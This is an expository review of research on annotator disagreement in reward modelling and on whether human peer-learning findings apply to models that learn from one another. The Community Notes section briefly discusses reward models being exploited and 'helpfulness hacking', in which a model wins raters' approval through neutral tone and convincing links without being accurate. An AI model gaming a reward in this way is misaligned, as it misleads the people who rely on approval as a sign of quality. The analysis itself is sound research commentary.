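Reviewers who compare the same two answers often split three to two, for any of four reasons. Two of them may have made an error because they were tired or careless. The question may be ambiguous. *Hidden Consensus*, a study of Malaysian reviewers by Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if the question means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it means the formation of Malaysia. Reviewers may differ in expertise, so that only one of them notices that a recommended dose is dangerous. Or they may understand the answers equally well but want different things, as people do when they discuss lowering the voting age.

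Each cause of disagreement calls for a different response. Extra votes or a check against the facts will usually correct an error. An ambiguous task needs clearer instructions, or an answer that covers both readings. If one reviewer knows the subject better, that is a reason to give their judgment more weight. None of these remedies settles a difference in values, because neither side has made a mistake. The developer has to choose a rule for combining the views, or let the model answer different people differently.

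The vote is three to two in every case, so a model trained only on vote counts can't tell the cases apart. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and attributes most disagreement to systematic causes such as ambiguity and context, so error is probably not the main cause.

### What happens to a split vote

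Most reward models trained on reviewers' choices use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the chance that a reviewer prefers A to B:

1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose 60% of reviewers prefer A. A soft label records that share, so the training loss is lowest when the formula also gives 0.6, which happens when the rewards differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A majority label records only that A won, so the loss keeps falling as the formula's output approaches 1. No finite difference in rewards gives exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart, just as it would after a unanimous vote.

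With five reviewers, soft labels set the difference between the two responses' scores at 0.41 for a three-to-two vote and 1.39 for four to one, and only a unanimous vote makes it grow without limit. Training on every reviewer's vote as a separate example has the same effect. Replacing the votes with the winning response discards the information about how divided the reviewers were.

A soft label also doesn't show how strongly each reviewer prefers an answer. A reward difference of 0.41 could mean that all the reviewers find the answers almost equally good, or that 60% strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. The author model also may not reproduce the split. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the best policy multiplies the original odds of A over B by exp(0.41/β), where β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the two answers were equally likely at first,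 the trained model gives A 60% of the time when β is 1, but 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

### Predicting a spread as well as an average

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train a reward model to predict both the average value of an answer and how widely opinions of it vary. If those opinions follow a normal distribution, the chance that a reviewer prefers A is

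Φ( (mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²) )

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability.

Comparisons alone can't determine the spread. If two answers both have a spread of 1, a difference of 0.36 between their means produces a 60% preference for the answer with the higher mean. A difference of 3.6 produces the same preference if both spreads are 10. Fang and colleagues therefore add two labels to each answer, recording whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at −1 and 1, an answer with an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 16% chance of clearing the high one has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2.

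The table shows how often reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B picked the better of two answers on RewardBench, a standard test. The columns give the source of the human votes.

| Training | MultiPref | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Mean and spread, no bars | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Mean and spread, with bars | 78.4–82.1% | 79.9–83.8% |

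Soft labels made reward models more accurate than majority labels did on one dataset and less accurate on the other. The bars helped on both. However, other models supplied the labels for the bars, either a separate reward model or one of two DeepSeek judges. The first three reward models in the table had no such help, so some of the improvement may come from the other models' knowledge of good answers rather than from a better estimate of disagreement.

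The case for soft labels is stronger on confidence. After training on a third dataset, PersonalLLM, the reward models predicted preferences on a second test. The average penalty for a wrong or overconfident prediction was 1.25 with majority labels, 0.73 with soft labels and 0.68 to 0.70 with the bars. A model that answered 50% every time would get 0.69. Training on majority labels had made the reward model badly overconfident. The best of the others predicted these preferences little better than a coin toss, but their confidence was appropriately low.

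Overconfidence matters once an author model starts to exploit the reward. Fang and colleagues trained a small author model by reinforcement learning, with a larger reward model scoring its answers. Answer quality soon fell when the reward came from majority labels or from a spread without error bars, but held up when the spread had error bars.

A developer can also score answers cautiously by subtracting 1.28 times the spread from the mean, which gives the level that 90% of opinions should exceed. An answer with a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 1.5 then scores −0.92, lower than an answer with a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.5, which scores −0.04. When Fang and colleagues picked the best of several answers, cautious scores of this kind led to better choices, again according to the larger reward model. Caution is sensible if the spread reflects doubt about quality. If the spread reflects a difference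 in values, the rule steers the model towards answers that few people dislike, which a developer may or may not want.

### Weighting reviewers by reliability

Reliability weighting assumes that some reviewers are right more often than others. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each comparison has a true result (A, B or a tie) that nobody observes. Their method, RGPO, starts with a guess at the true results. It then estimates how often each reviewer reports A, B or a tie for each possible true result, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. A reviewer's reliability is their average chance of reporting the true result.

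RGPO then drops the comparisons it classifies as ties and trains on the rest with DPO or a related method. Comparisons on which reliable reviewers agree get more weight. With the standard setting, a unanimous vote has a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote among equally reliable reviewers has a weight of 0.51. The split vote still has a single winner, so training moves the model towards the same result as a unanimous vote would, but more slowly.

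The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three preference methods on two datasets, with and without RGPO, and measured how often the resulting models beat an older GPT-4 model in automated comparisons. RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores. With DPO on the MultiPref data, it raised Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. The largest gains came with SimPO, which had performed very poorly on one dataset without RGPO. On that dataset, RGPO raised Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% the model scored before any of this training.

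It isn't clear that these gains come from knowing which reviewers to trust. RGPO classified 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, so it also discarded many more contested examples. Removing the comparisons reviewers said they were least confident about gave a win rate of only 36.1%, so discarding doubtful data doesn't fully explain the gains. But no experiment dropped as many split votes as RGPO did without estimating reliability. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its reviewers, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of votes as one person, and RGPO still helped.

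RGPO infers the truth largely from agreement, so the main danger is that it can mistake reviewers in the minority for poor ones. Suppose eight of ten reviewers consistently prefer blunt answers and two prefer tactful ones. The method will probably rate blunt answers as better and the two reviewers as unreliable. If three reviewers with a reliability of 0.8 then vote for A and two with a reliability of 0.3 vote for B, A's share of the vote rises from 60% unweighted to 2.4/3.0, or 80%, weighted. If a reviewer opposes the majority often enough, the method can even count their vote for B as evidence for A, because it estimates that they usually report the opposite of the truth.

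The same could happen to a lone expert among laypeople. Scoring reviewers on questions with known answers would avoid this, but no such questions exist for differences in values. Reliability estimates are also poor for reviewers who have done little labelling. In MultiPref, the reviewers with the lowest estimated reliability were mostly those who had labelled very few comparisons.

### Answers that a single winner hides

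A model trained to prefer the most popular answer over another learns to avoid the other answer, even if most reviewers would accept it. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge model-written answers to 107 questions on subjects such as religion, work and language. Three participants judged each question's three answers, and each could accept as many as they liked.

On 85 of the questions (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. The third answer in each set came first on only 14 questions but had majority support on 73. On a question about using Malay in a private company, picking a winner would discard an answer that two participants accepted, which explained the tension between Malay as the national language and the way private companies communicate. All three participants accepted another answer, which took a pragmatic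 corporate view.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of Malaysia's cultural variety than it might appear. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have reached a majority on about 80% of questions. The result follows from participants being fairly easy to satisfy, and a similar study on another topic, such as dinner recipes, might well produce the same number. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some of the hidden answers reflected a different point of view.

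The objection to picking a single winner applies regardless of why people accept several answers. It is strongest for preference pairs with majority labels and weaker for soft labels, which give similar rewards to two almost equally popular answers. A reward could also treat every answer above an agreed level of acceptance as equally good. Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, so their work doesn't show how well any of these options would preserve the variety of accepted answers.

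### Can a reasoning model predict the split?

Few datasets have several votes on every answer, so a developer might ask a model to estimate how people would split. Ni and colleagues tested 60 set-ups on three tasks: detecting hate speech, classifying the emotion in a post and choosing between chatbot answers. The set-ups combined five model sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters, three kinds of reasoning, two ways of getting a prediction from the model, and prompts with or without examples.

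The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 models, whose reasoning comes from training with verifiable rewards, with ordinary chat models of the same size. The chat models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. For items on which between a third and a half of the reviewers disagreed with the majority, the table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted and actual shares of reviewers giving a label. The prompts contained no examples.

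| Task | Ordinary, direct answer | Ordinary, step by step | DeepSeek-R1 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

In all five rows, the R1 models did worse than ordinary models that reasoned step by step, although they beat direct answers in four. When prompts included examples, the R1 models had the largest gap in four rows. Across 50 matched comparisons on these contested items, they beat the ordinary models only 18% of the time. Making them think longer did not clearly improve their results. On randomly chosen items, where reviewers mostly agreed, the results were mixed.

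All the models did poorly on the contested items. Because the real split was always between 50–50 and about 67–33, always answering 50% would have given a gap of at most 16.7 points, smaller than any in the table. The models tended to expect much more agreement than there was.

Ni and colleagues read the reasoning in 40 cases where R1 and its ordinary counterpart made different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the written guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's reasoning considered people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer could plausibly produce this pattern. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of verifiable rewards, because it compares existing models whose training differed in several ways. The four smaller R1 models also had no verifiable rewards of their own and were instead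 trained to imitate the largest one's reasoning.

Real votes remain valuable. Small models trained on thousands of human labels came closer to reviewers' actual split than the best large model on four of the five sets of contested items. One of them, ModernBERT, was off by only 9.4 points on the contested chatbot answers. But on randomly chosen chatbot answers, its predictions had almost no correlation (0.003) with how much reviewers disagreed, so it had probably learned to predict a nearly even split every time. Another small model, DeBERTa, did learn to recognise contested posts in the hate-speech data, with a correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.46 for the best large model.

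### Letting people who disagree revise the text

A model can also use disagreement to write something that more people accept. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts a statement on behalf of a group with mixed opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five spent 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to privatise the National Health Service:

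1. Each member privately wrote an opinion.
2. The system wrote several statements from the opinions. The members ranked them, and a ranked-choice vote picked one.
3. Each member privately criticised that statement, and the system wrote revised versions using the critiques.
4. The members ranked the revisions, then chose between the best revision and the best original.

The system uses two models, both fine-tuned on data from such sessions. One writes many candidate statements. The other, a personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates based on that member's written opinion. A program then holds a simulated election and shows the group the candidates that do best. Critiques change the statement during a session but not the models' weights. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, reports that the simulated election contributed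 most to the statements' popularity.

This design keeps people's preferences separate until the vote, whereas an ordinary reward model merges them into one score. The outcome still depends on the voting rule. Suppose three members rate statement X at 6 and Y at 5, while the other two rate X at 1 and Y at 5. Y has the higher average, but X wins a ranked vote by three to two. The essay defends rankings because one person's strength of feeling is hard to compare with another's, and because people could exaggerate theirs to gain influence. However, a ranked vote can override strong objections from a minority.

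After critiques, the group statements gave more weight to minority views. Tessler and colleagues used a text-comparison model to estimate how far each statement leaned towards each side. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their weight rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in the revised ones. Members preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. To check that this wasn't just because the system had a second attempt, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which received the critiques. The participants preferred the statements that used their critiques.

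Members preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with brief training and a bonus for winning, not professionals, and this comparison had no round of critiques. The system's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

The discussions also changed people's minds. The gap between the two sides' shares of a group grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups, the proportion of groups in full agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions didn't move closer together. Opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. A sample of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population showed a similar rise in agreement over three weekly sessions.

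None of this shows that people reasoned better. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more logical than the mediators', but they were judging how the text read. The system doesn't check facts, and the sessions with the representative sample left out the expert testimony a citizens' assembly would normally hear. The essay acknowledges that the design put counting opinions fairly ahead of judging their substance. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75% after discussion, but the study didn't measure whether people could give better reasons for that view or knew more about prisons.

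### Training on approval from opposed raters

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, adds short notes to posts that may mislead people. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and an algorithm publishes those that appeal to people who usually disagree. It models each rating as

overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

and publishes a note when its helpfulness term is high enough. To see the effect, leave out the first two terms and give the two political sides viewpoints of +1 and −1. Suppose eight raters from one side all score a note 1 and two from the other side score it 0. The plain average is 0.8, but the ratings fit a helpfulness of 0.5 and a note viewpoint of 0.5. A second note that averages 0.7 on both sides has a helpfulness of 0.7, so it ranks higher despite its lower average.

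*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this helpfulness term as a training reward. A reward model would predict the ratings that many kinds of user would give a note, and a program would calculate the note's expected helpfulness from those ratings. The author model would then learn to write notes that score well, while people would still decide which notes appear. The paper reports no trained model.

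X has since deployed a writer trained on this kind of data. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe a version of Grok that learned from what people had previously found helpful. In June 2026, the system that includes it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published notes, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. The system also uses a standard version of Grok, picks posts likely to earn a published note, filters its drafts and deletes notes that start badly. Miller and colleagues don't separate the effect of training from that of the other parts, so it's unclear from these figures how much the model learned from the ratings.

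A model without training for the task also wrote notes that rated well. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) used GPT-5-mini to write 1,614 notes on X over three months, with Grok doing the research. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human notes with neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher with right-leaning ones. X published 13% of the model's notes and 18% of the human ones. The model often had to wait until users had flagged a post, so its notes came later and got fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness, at 0.21 against 0.18.

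The most direct evidence on quality is mixed. The model cited more reputable sources than people did. But among unfavourable or lukewarm ratings, raters marked the model's notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% and 22.6%). They more often said the model's notes weren't needed, frequently because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Li and Bakker didn't check the notes' accuracy independently.

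Requiring approval from opposed raters makes it harder for a model to win by flattering one side, but it protects less against tricks that work on everyone, such as a neutral tone and a convincing set of links. Li and colleagues call this risk helpfulness hacking, a form of judge hacking. They also expect a model trained only for the score to settle on bland, uniform notes, and they suggest adding a reward for new styles and approaches. That would address the blandness but not the accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Those notes were written before X allowed AI writers, so they don't show whether approval is still a good sign of accuracy when a model has learned to seek it.

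## Which findings about human peer learning carry over to models, and which do not?

When students discuss a question and vote again, more of them usually pick the right answer. Some have understood the idea, but others may have copied a confident neighbour. Education researchers tell the two apart by asking a new question on the same idea, which each student answers alone. After a discussion of 3(x − 2) = 12, for example, a teacher could ask students to solve 5(x − 1) = 20. Understanding and copying also need to be told apart when models train on one another's work, and some researchers cite classroom studies as a reason to expect such training to succeed.

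### Answering a new question alone

Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Why peer discussion improves student performance on in-class concept questions*, ran this test in a genetics course with 350 students at the University of Colorado Boulder. Sixteen times during the term, the students answered a question alone, discussed it with their neighbours and voted again. They then answered a second question alone, before anyone told them the answer to the first. Porter, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Peer Instruction*, repeated the experiment in two computing courses, computer architecture (51 students) and theory of computation (45 students). They tossed a coin to decide which question of each pair came first, in case one was easier.

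| Course | Right at first | Right after discussion | Right on the new question | Wrong answers corrected in discussion | Right answers abandoned in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | 52% | 68% | 73% | 42% | 8% |
| Computer architecture | 50% | 73% | 65% | 59% | 14% |
| Theory of computation | 49% | 60% | 50–52% | 48% | 28% |

*The third and fourth columns combine the branches of published flow charts. One branch of the theory chart doesn't add up to 100%, hence the range.*

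In genetics, 77% of the students who changed from a wrong answer to the right one also answered the new question correctly, compared with 90% of those who had been right both times. Students who had only copied an answer would have done much worse. Porter and colleagues divide the first percentage by the second, which gives 86% for genetics. The same calculation gives 89% for architecture and 85% for theory. They conclude that most students who could have learned from the discussion did.

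This ratio can exaggerate the benefit, because students who changed to the right answer may have half known it already. In the theory course, the ratio was 85% even though the class as a whole did little better on the new question than on the first. The design also has no group that skipped the discussion, so it can't separate the effect of talking from that of thinking about the topic for longer. Scheffer, in *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al.*, points out that 44% of the genetics students who were wrong both before and after the discussion got the new question right. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so these students had probably learned something too.

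Models show a similar benefit, but only after training. Models trained with ILR or HACPO learned from their peers' work on one set of problems, then solved more problems from other sets without their peers. HACPO's experiments also include a control that the classroom studies lack, a model that trained alone on the same number of solutions.

Discussion often works less well for models than for students. By the earlier formula for changed answers, the genetics class gained 0.48 × 0.42 − 0.52 × 0.08, or 16 percentage points. At those rates, discussion would help any class that started below 84%. Among models, discussion left average accuracy roughly flat in the debates run by Choi and colleagues, and often lowered it in those run by Wynn and colleagues. But students don't always do as well as the genetics class. At the theory students' rates, discussion would lower the accuracy of any class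 that started above 63%.

*Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning from In-Class Concept Questions* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011) found that peer discussion followed by an instructor's explanation improved students' performance more than either did alone. The explanation alone didn't help the strongest students. CoRe and ILR use an answer key, which shows whether a solution is correct but doesn't explain why. Comparing a peer exchange, a stronger model's explanation and the two combined would test whether the combined approach also works best for models.

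### When nobody starts with the right answer

Smith and colleagues also report that discussion improved understanding in groups where nobody knew the answer at first, which should be common on hard questions. On the hardest questions in the architecture course, only 24% of students were right at the first vote. If they had formed groups of three at random, a student with a wrong answer would have had a 1 − 0.76² = 42% chance of sitting with someone who was right. After the discussion, 40% of the students who had been wrong had the right answer. Either students who knew the answer persuaded nearly everyone they sat with, or some groups where nobody was right at first worked it out or guessed it.

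Brundage, Malespina and Singh (2023), in *Peer interaction facilitates co-construction of knowledge in quantum mechanics*, found that physics students working together could also solve problems that none of them could solve alone. They treat this separately from the simpler case, in which at least one member of the group was right and at least one was wrong.

Schwarz, Neuman and Biezuner (2000), in *Two wrongs may make a right ... If they argue together!*, looked for the conditions that make this possible. They tested 30 low-achieving students, aged about 15, on comparing decimals. A student who reads the digits after the point as a whole number will think 0.125 is larger than 0.3. One who believes longer decimals are always smaller will think 0.3 is larger than 0.45. Each wrong rule gives the right answer where the other fails. If two students disagree about which of two unequal numbers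 is larger, one must be right, and a calculator can show which.

The researchers formed seven pairs of students with different misconceptions, four pairs with the same misconception, and four pairs in which one student was wrong and the other was right. Each pair worked on a card task designed to bring out disagreements. Two days later, the students answered a new questionnaire alone. In all seven pairs with different misconceptions, at least one student had learned to compare decimals correctly. Only one of the four students paired with someone who was right had learned to do so, and no one in the pairs with the same misconception had.

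These numbers are too small to show that a wrong partner is better than a right one. A pair of wrong students also has two chances of success, while a mixed pair has only one. If each student independently had a 50% chance of learning, at least one student would learn in all seven pairs 13% of the time (0.75⁷). But the researchers confirmed the main effect with another 72 students. They conclude that the effect can occur when two students disagree, use different strategies and have a way to test their ideas.

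Results from models fit the first two conditions. Yang and colleagues found that two samples from Qwen2.5-7B shared a wrong answer more often than samples from Qwen2.5-7B and another model did. A copy is therefore more like a partner with the same misconception, and in ILR, Llama gained less from training with a copy of itself than with a different model. CoRe gives no hint when both peers fail, so it can't test that case. A direct test would sort pairs of models by their misconceptions before training them, but nobody seems to have done this.

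### Mixed-ability groups

Lou and colleagues (1996) reviewed experiments on small groups within school classes, including 20 comparisons of same-ability and mixed-ability groups. Same-ability groups did slightly better on average, by 0.12 standard deviations, but the effect varied widely with students' attainment. According to SUMMA (2019), an education research organisation, same-ability grouping lowered low attainers' results by 0.60 standard deviations, and raised middle attainers' results by 0.51 and high attainers' by 0.09. An average low attainer in a same-ability group therefore did about as well as a low attainer at the 27th percentile in a mixed group.

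SUMMA advises caution about these subgroup figures. It also lists a 1992 review by Kulik and Kulik that gives +0.16 for low attainers, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In *Within-class grouping* (2020), Lou's team replied to a critic who favoured whole-class teaching, arguing that their results varied, but not so much that they were meaningless.

The model results fit this pattern at both ends of the ability range. Llama, the weakest model in ILR, gained more from a stronger peer than from a copy of itself, and the strongest model did almost equally well with either of the others. But a copy shares Llama's errors as well as its ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability. A fairer test would pair Llama with a different model of equal ability.

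The finding about middle attainers has no counterpart in the model experiments, most of which used pairs. Lin and colleagues also trained three models together, but without a group of three equally skilled models for comparison. The human figures also partly reflect teaching, since Lou and colleagues found that small groups work best when teachers adapt their methods and materials to them.

### Giving a review or using one

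Lundstrom and Baker (2009), in *To give is better than to receive*, studied 91 students in nine English classes at Brigham Young University. For a semester, 45 students practised commenting on other people's essays ("givers") and 46 practised using comments ("receivers"). Between timed essays at the beginning and end of the semester, the givers' writing improved more than the receivers'.

Both groups worked on the same sample essays by students from outside the class, according to *How does giving comments in peer assessment affect students? (Part 3)*, a blog post about the study. The receivers rewrote these essays using comments in the margins. They didn't get comments on their own work, though the study's title suggests they did. The experiment therefore compares writing a critique with carrying one out, and can't show whether writing critiques is better than getting feedback on one's own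 draft.

The benefit of giving feedback was clear only for beginners, who improved most in organisation, development and coherence. Among intermediate students, those who gave feedback had no significant advantage overall. The researchers also assigned whole classes to each group, so differences between teachers could have affected the results. The paper is based on a thesis, *Teaching Writing Through Peer Revising and Reviewing* (Lundstrom, 2006), in which students' comfort with writing and their desire to learn how to use feedback also predicted the results.

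Sotoudehnama and Pilehvari (2016), in *The Impact of Peer Review on EFL Learners' Writing Proficiency*, repeated the experiment in Tehran and randomly assigned individual students to groups. After three training sessions, 37 givers averaged 30.6 on a final essay, compared with 23.7 for 35 receivers. The maximum score appears to be 60, with ten points for each of six aspects of writing. The givers had gained 11.4 points, so if both groups started at the same level, the receivers gained about 4.6. Stronger and weaker writers benefited about equally. Other research on giving comments has had mixed results, particularly when students then wrote about a different topic.

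Of the four human findings, this one has the closest match in model training. In *Critique Fine-Tuning* and CAFT, models learned more from writing critiques than from writing answers or corrections. But these models imitated critiques from a model that was stronger or had the answer key, while the students had to find the faults themselves. Self-critique fine-tuning is closer to what the students did, but it hardly helped the smallest models, whereas in Lundstrom and Baker's study beginners gained the most.

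Song and colleagues came closest to comparing giving feedback with receiving it. They tested feedback modelling, which resembles giving a review, against self-distillation, which resembles using one. Feedback modelling did better on three of five tasks and worse on two. There is good evidence that a model can learn by writing critiques, but not that this is generally better than learning from critiques of its own work.

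### Copies that read one another's notes

Luo, Du and colleagues (2025) based LeaP, the method in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, on the finding that discussion corrects students' mistakes and does little harm to those who are already right. In one study they cite (Giuliodori and colleagues, 2006), physiology students corrected 57% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 7% of their right ones. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that had started badly could recover by reading others' unfinished work.

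They first measured how much a bad start lowers accuracy. For each model, they took ten wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems that the model sometimes solved, and kept the first 15% of each. The model then continued each of these openings 16 times. Its accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when it started from nothing, even though it still had most of the solution to write.

With LeaP, many copies of a model work on the same problem in parallel. Every few thousand tokens, each copy summarises its progress in at most 256 tokens and reads summaries from a few of the others. For a model with 14 billion parameters, a bad start lowered the score by 19.9 points without LeaP and by 7.8 points with it.

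LeaP works while the model answers and doesn't change its weights. Small models sometimes summarised badly or ignored useful notes, so the researchers also trained a version called LeaP-T. They had a 32B model solve about 1,000 older AIME problems using LeaP, then fine-tuned three smaller models on the solutions that had correct answers and short enough summaries. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems, for one copy's answer and for a majority vote among 32 copies.

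| Model | One copy, no notes | One copy, LeaP | One copy, LeaP-T | Vote, no notes | Vote, LeaP | Vote, LeaP-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 25.7% | 28.0% | 36.7% | 35.6% | 45.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.2% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 57.8% | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 53.3% | 60.9% | 61.1% | 66.7% | 67.8% | 71.1% |

Without training, LeaP improved individual answers much more than it improved the vote. For the 14B model, one copy gained 7.6 points while the vote gained 1.1, equivalent to one AIME problem. Much of the benefit may therefore come from copies adopting an answer that a vote would have found anyway. Without training, one copy using LeaP was also less accurate than a vote among copies that had never communicated.

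The training also improved the vote, by 3 to 10 points over untrained LeaP. Learning from the 32B model doesn't by itself explain the gains, because fine-tuning on solutions that model wrote without LeaP slightly lowered the accuracy of a single copy. But the LeaP-T models had their peers' notes during the tests, so the results show that they learned to use notes, but not whether they would solve more problems alone, which is what the genetics experiment tested in students.

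Two of LeaP's tests resemble the human studies of groups in which no member had the right answer. In the first, all 16 copies began with the first 30% of a wrong solution. They reached the right answer 41.9% of the time with LeaP and 28.8% without it. Since more than a quarter recovered without help, most groups probably had at least one copy that found the right approach and could pass it on. In the second, LeaP solved some problems that the model had failed in all 32 independent attempts. But a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will fail 32 times in a row about half the time, so another 32 attempts without notes might also have solved a few.

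LeaP also roughly tests whether it helps to hear from someone who thinks differently. It gave each copy notes from either the four most similar copies or the four most different. Averaged over four tests, the different notes worked better by 2.8 points for the 7B model, 0.3 for the 14B model and 1.0 for QwQ-32B. This agrees with the study of decimals, but LeaP measured similarity only by the notes' spelling, so two descriptions of the same mistake in different words would count as different.

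### Where the comparison breaks down

Students learn during a discussion, but a model's weights change only when a separate step trains on some of the text, so someone has to choose which text to use. CoRe and ILR choose it with an answer key. Students can still learn from a discussion that ends in the wrong answer, as the 44% figure from the genetics course suggests, but a reward for correctness teaches a model nothing when every answer in a group is wrong. The model then needs another signal, such as a critique.

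Adding a thirtieth student to a class is likely to bring in more new ideas than adding a thirtieth copy of a model to a group of copies. Classmates often share misconceptions, but they have had different teachers and experiences. In LeaP, all the peers are copies of one model, and even models from different developers have learned from much of the same text.

Students and models also have different incentives. In the two computing courses, students earned participation credit by answering at least 80% of the questions in each class, so they got no extra credit for persuading a neighbour. Debate training rewards a critic for winning, and Co-RL rewards a model for agreeing with its peer. Evidence that students learn from discussion can't show what models will learn from such rewards.

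A student usually has to put a neighbour's explanation into their own words, whereas a model can reproduce thousands of tokens exactly. CoRe trims its hints to limit copying. Copying can still help a model learn, as in HACPO, whose gains came from training on peers' complete solutions. But it failed badly when small models imitated a stronger model's full runs on WebShop. For both models and students, asking a new question is a better test of learning than checking whether they copied.

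Some papers use the classroom only as motivation. Lin and colleagues describe ILR's exchange as a simulation of human discussion, and cite research on students to support switching between cooperation and competition. Their experiments compare ILR only with other ways of training models. One of the models did about as well when the switching ignored the question's difficulty, so ILR's gains don't depend on whether the claim about students is true. Luo and colleagues went further and tested whether notes from peers correct mistakes without spoiling right answers. On the one AIME problem where they traced individual changes, 13 of 32 answers went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong. Students in the theory course, by comparison, abandoned more than a quarter of their right answers.
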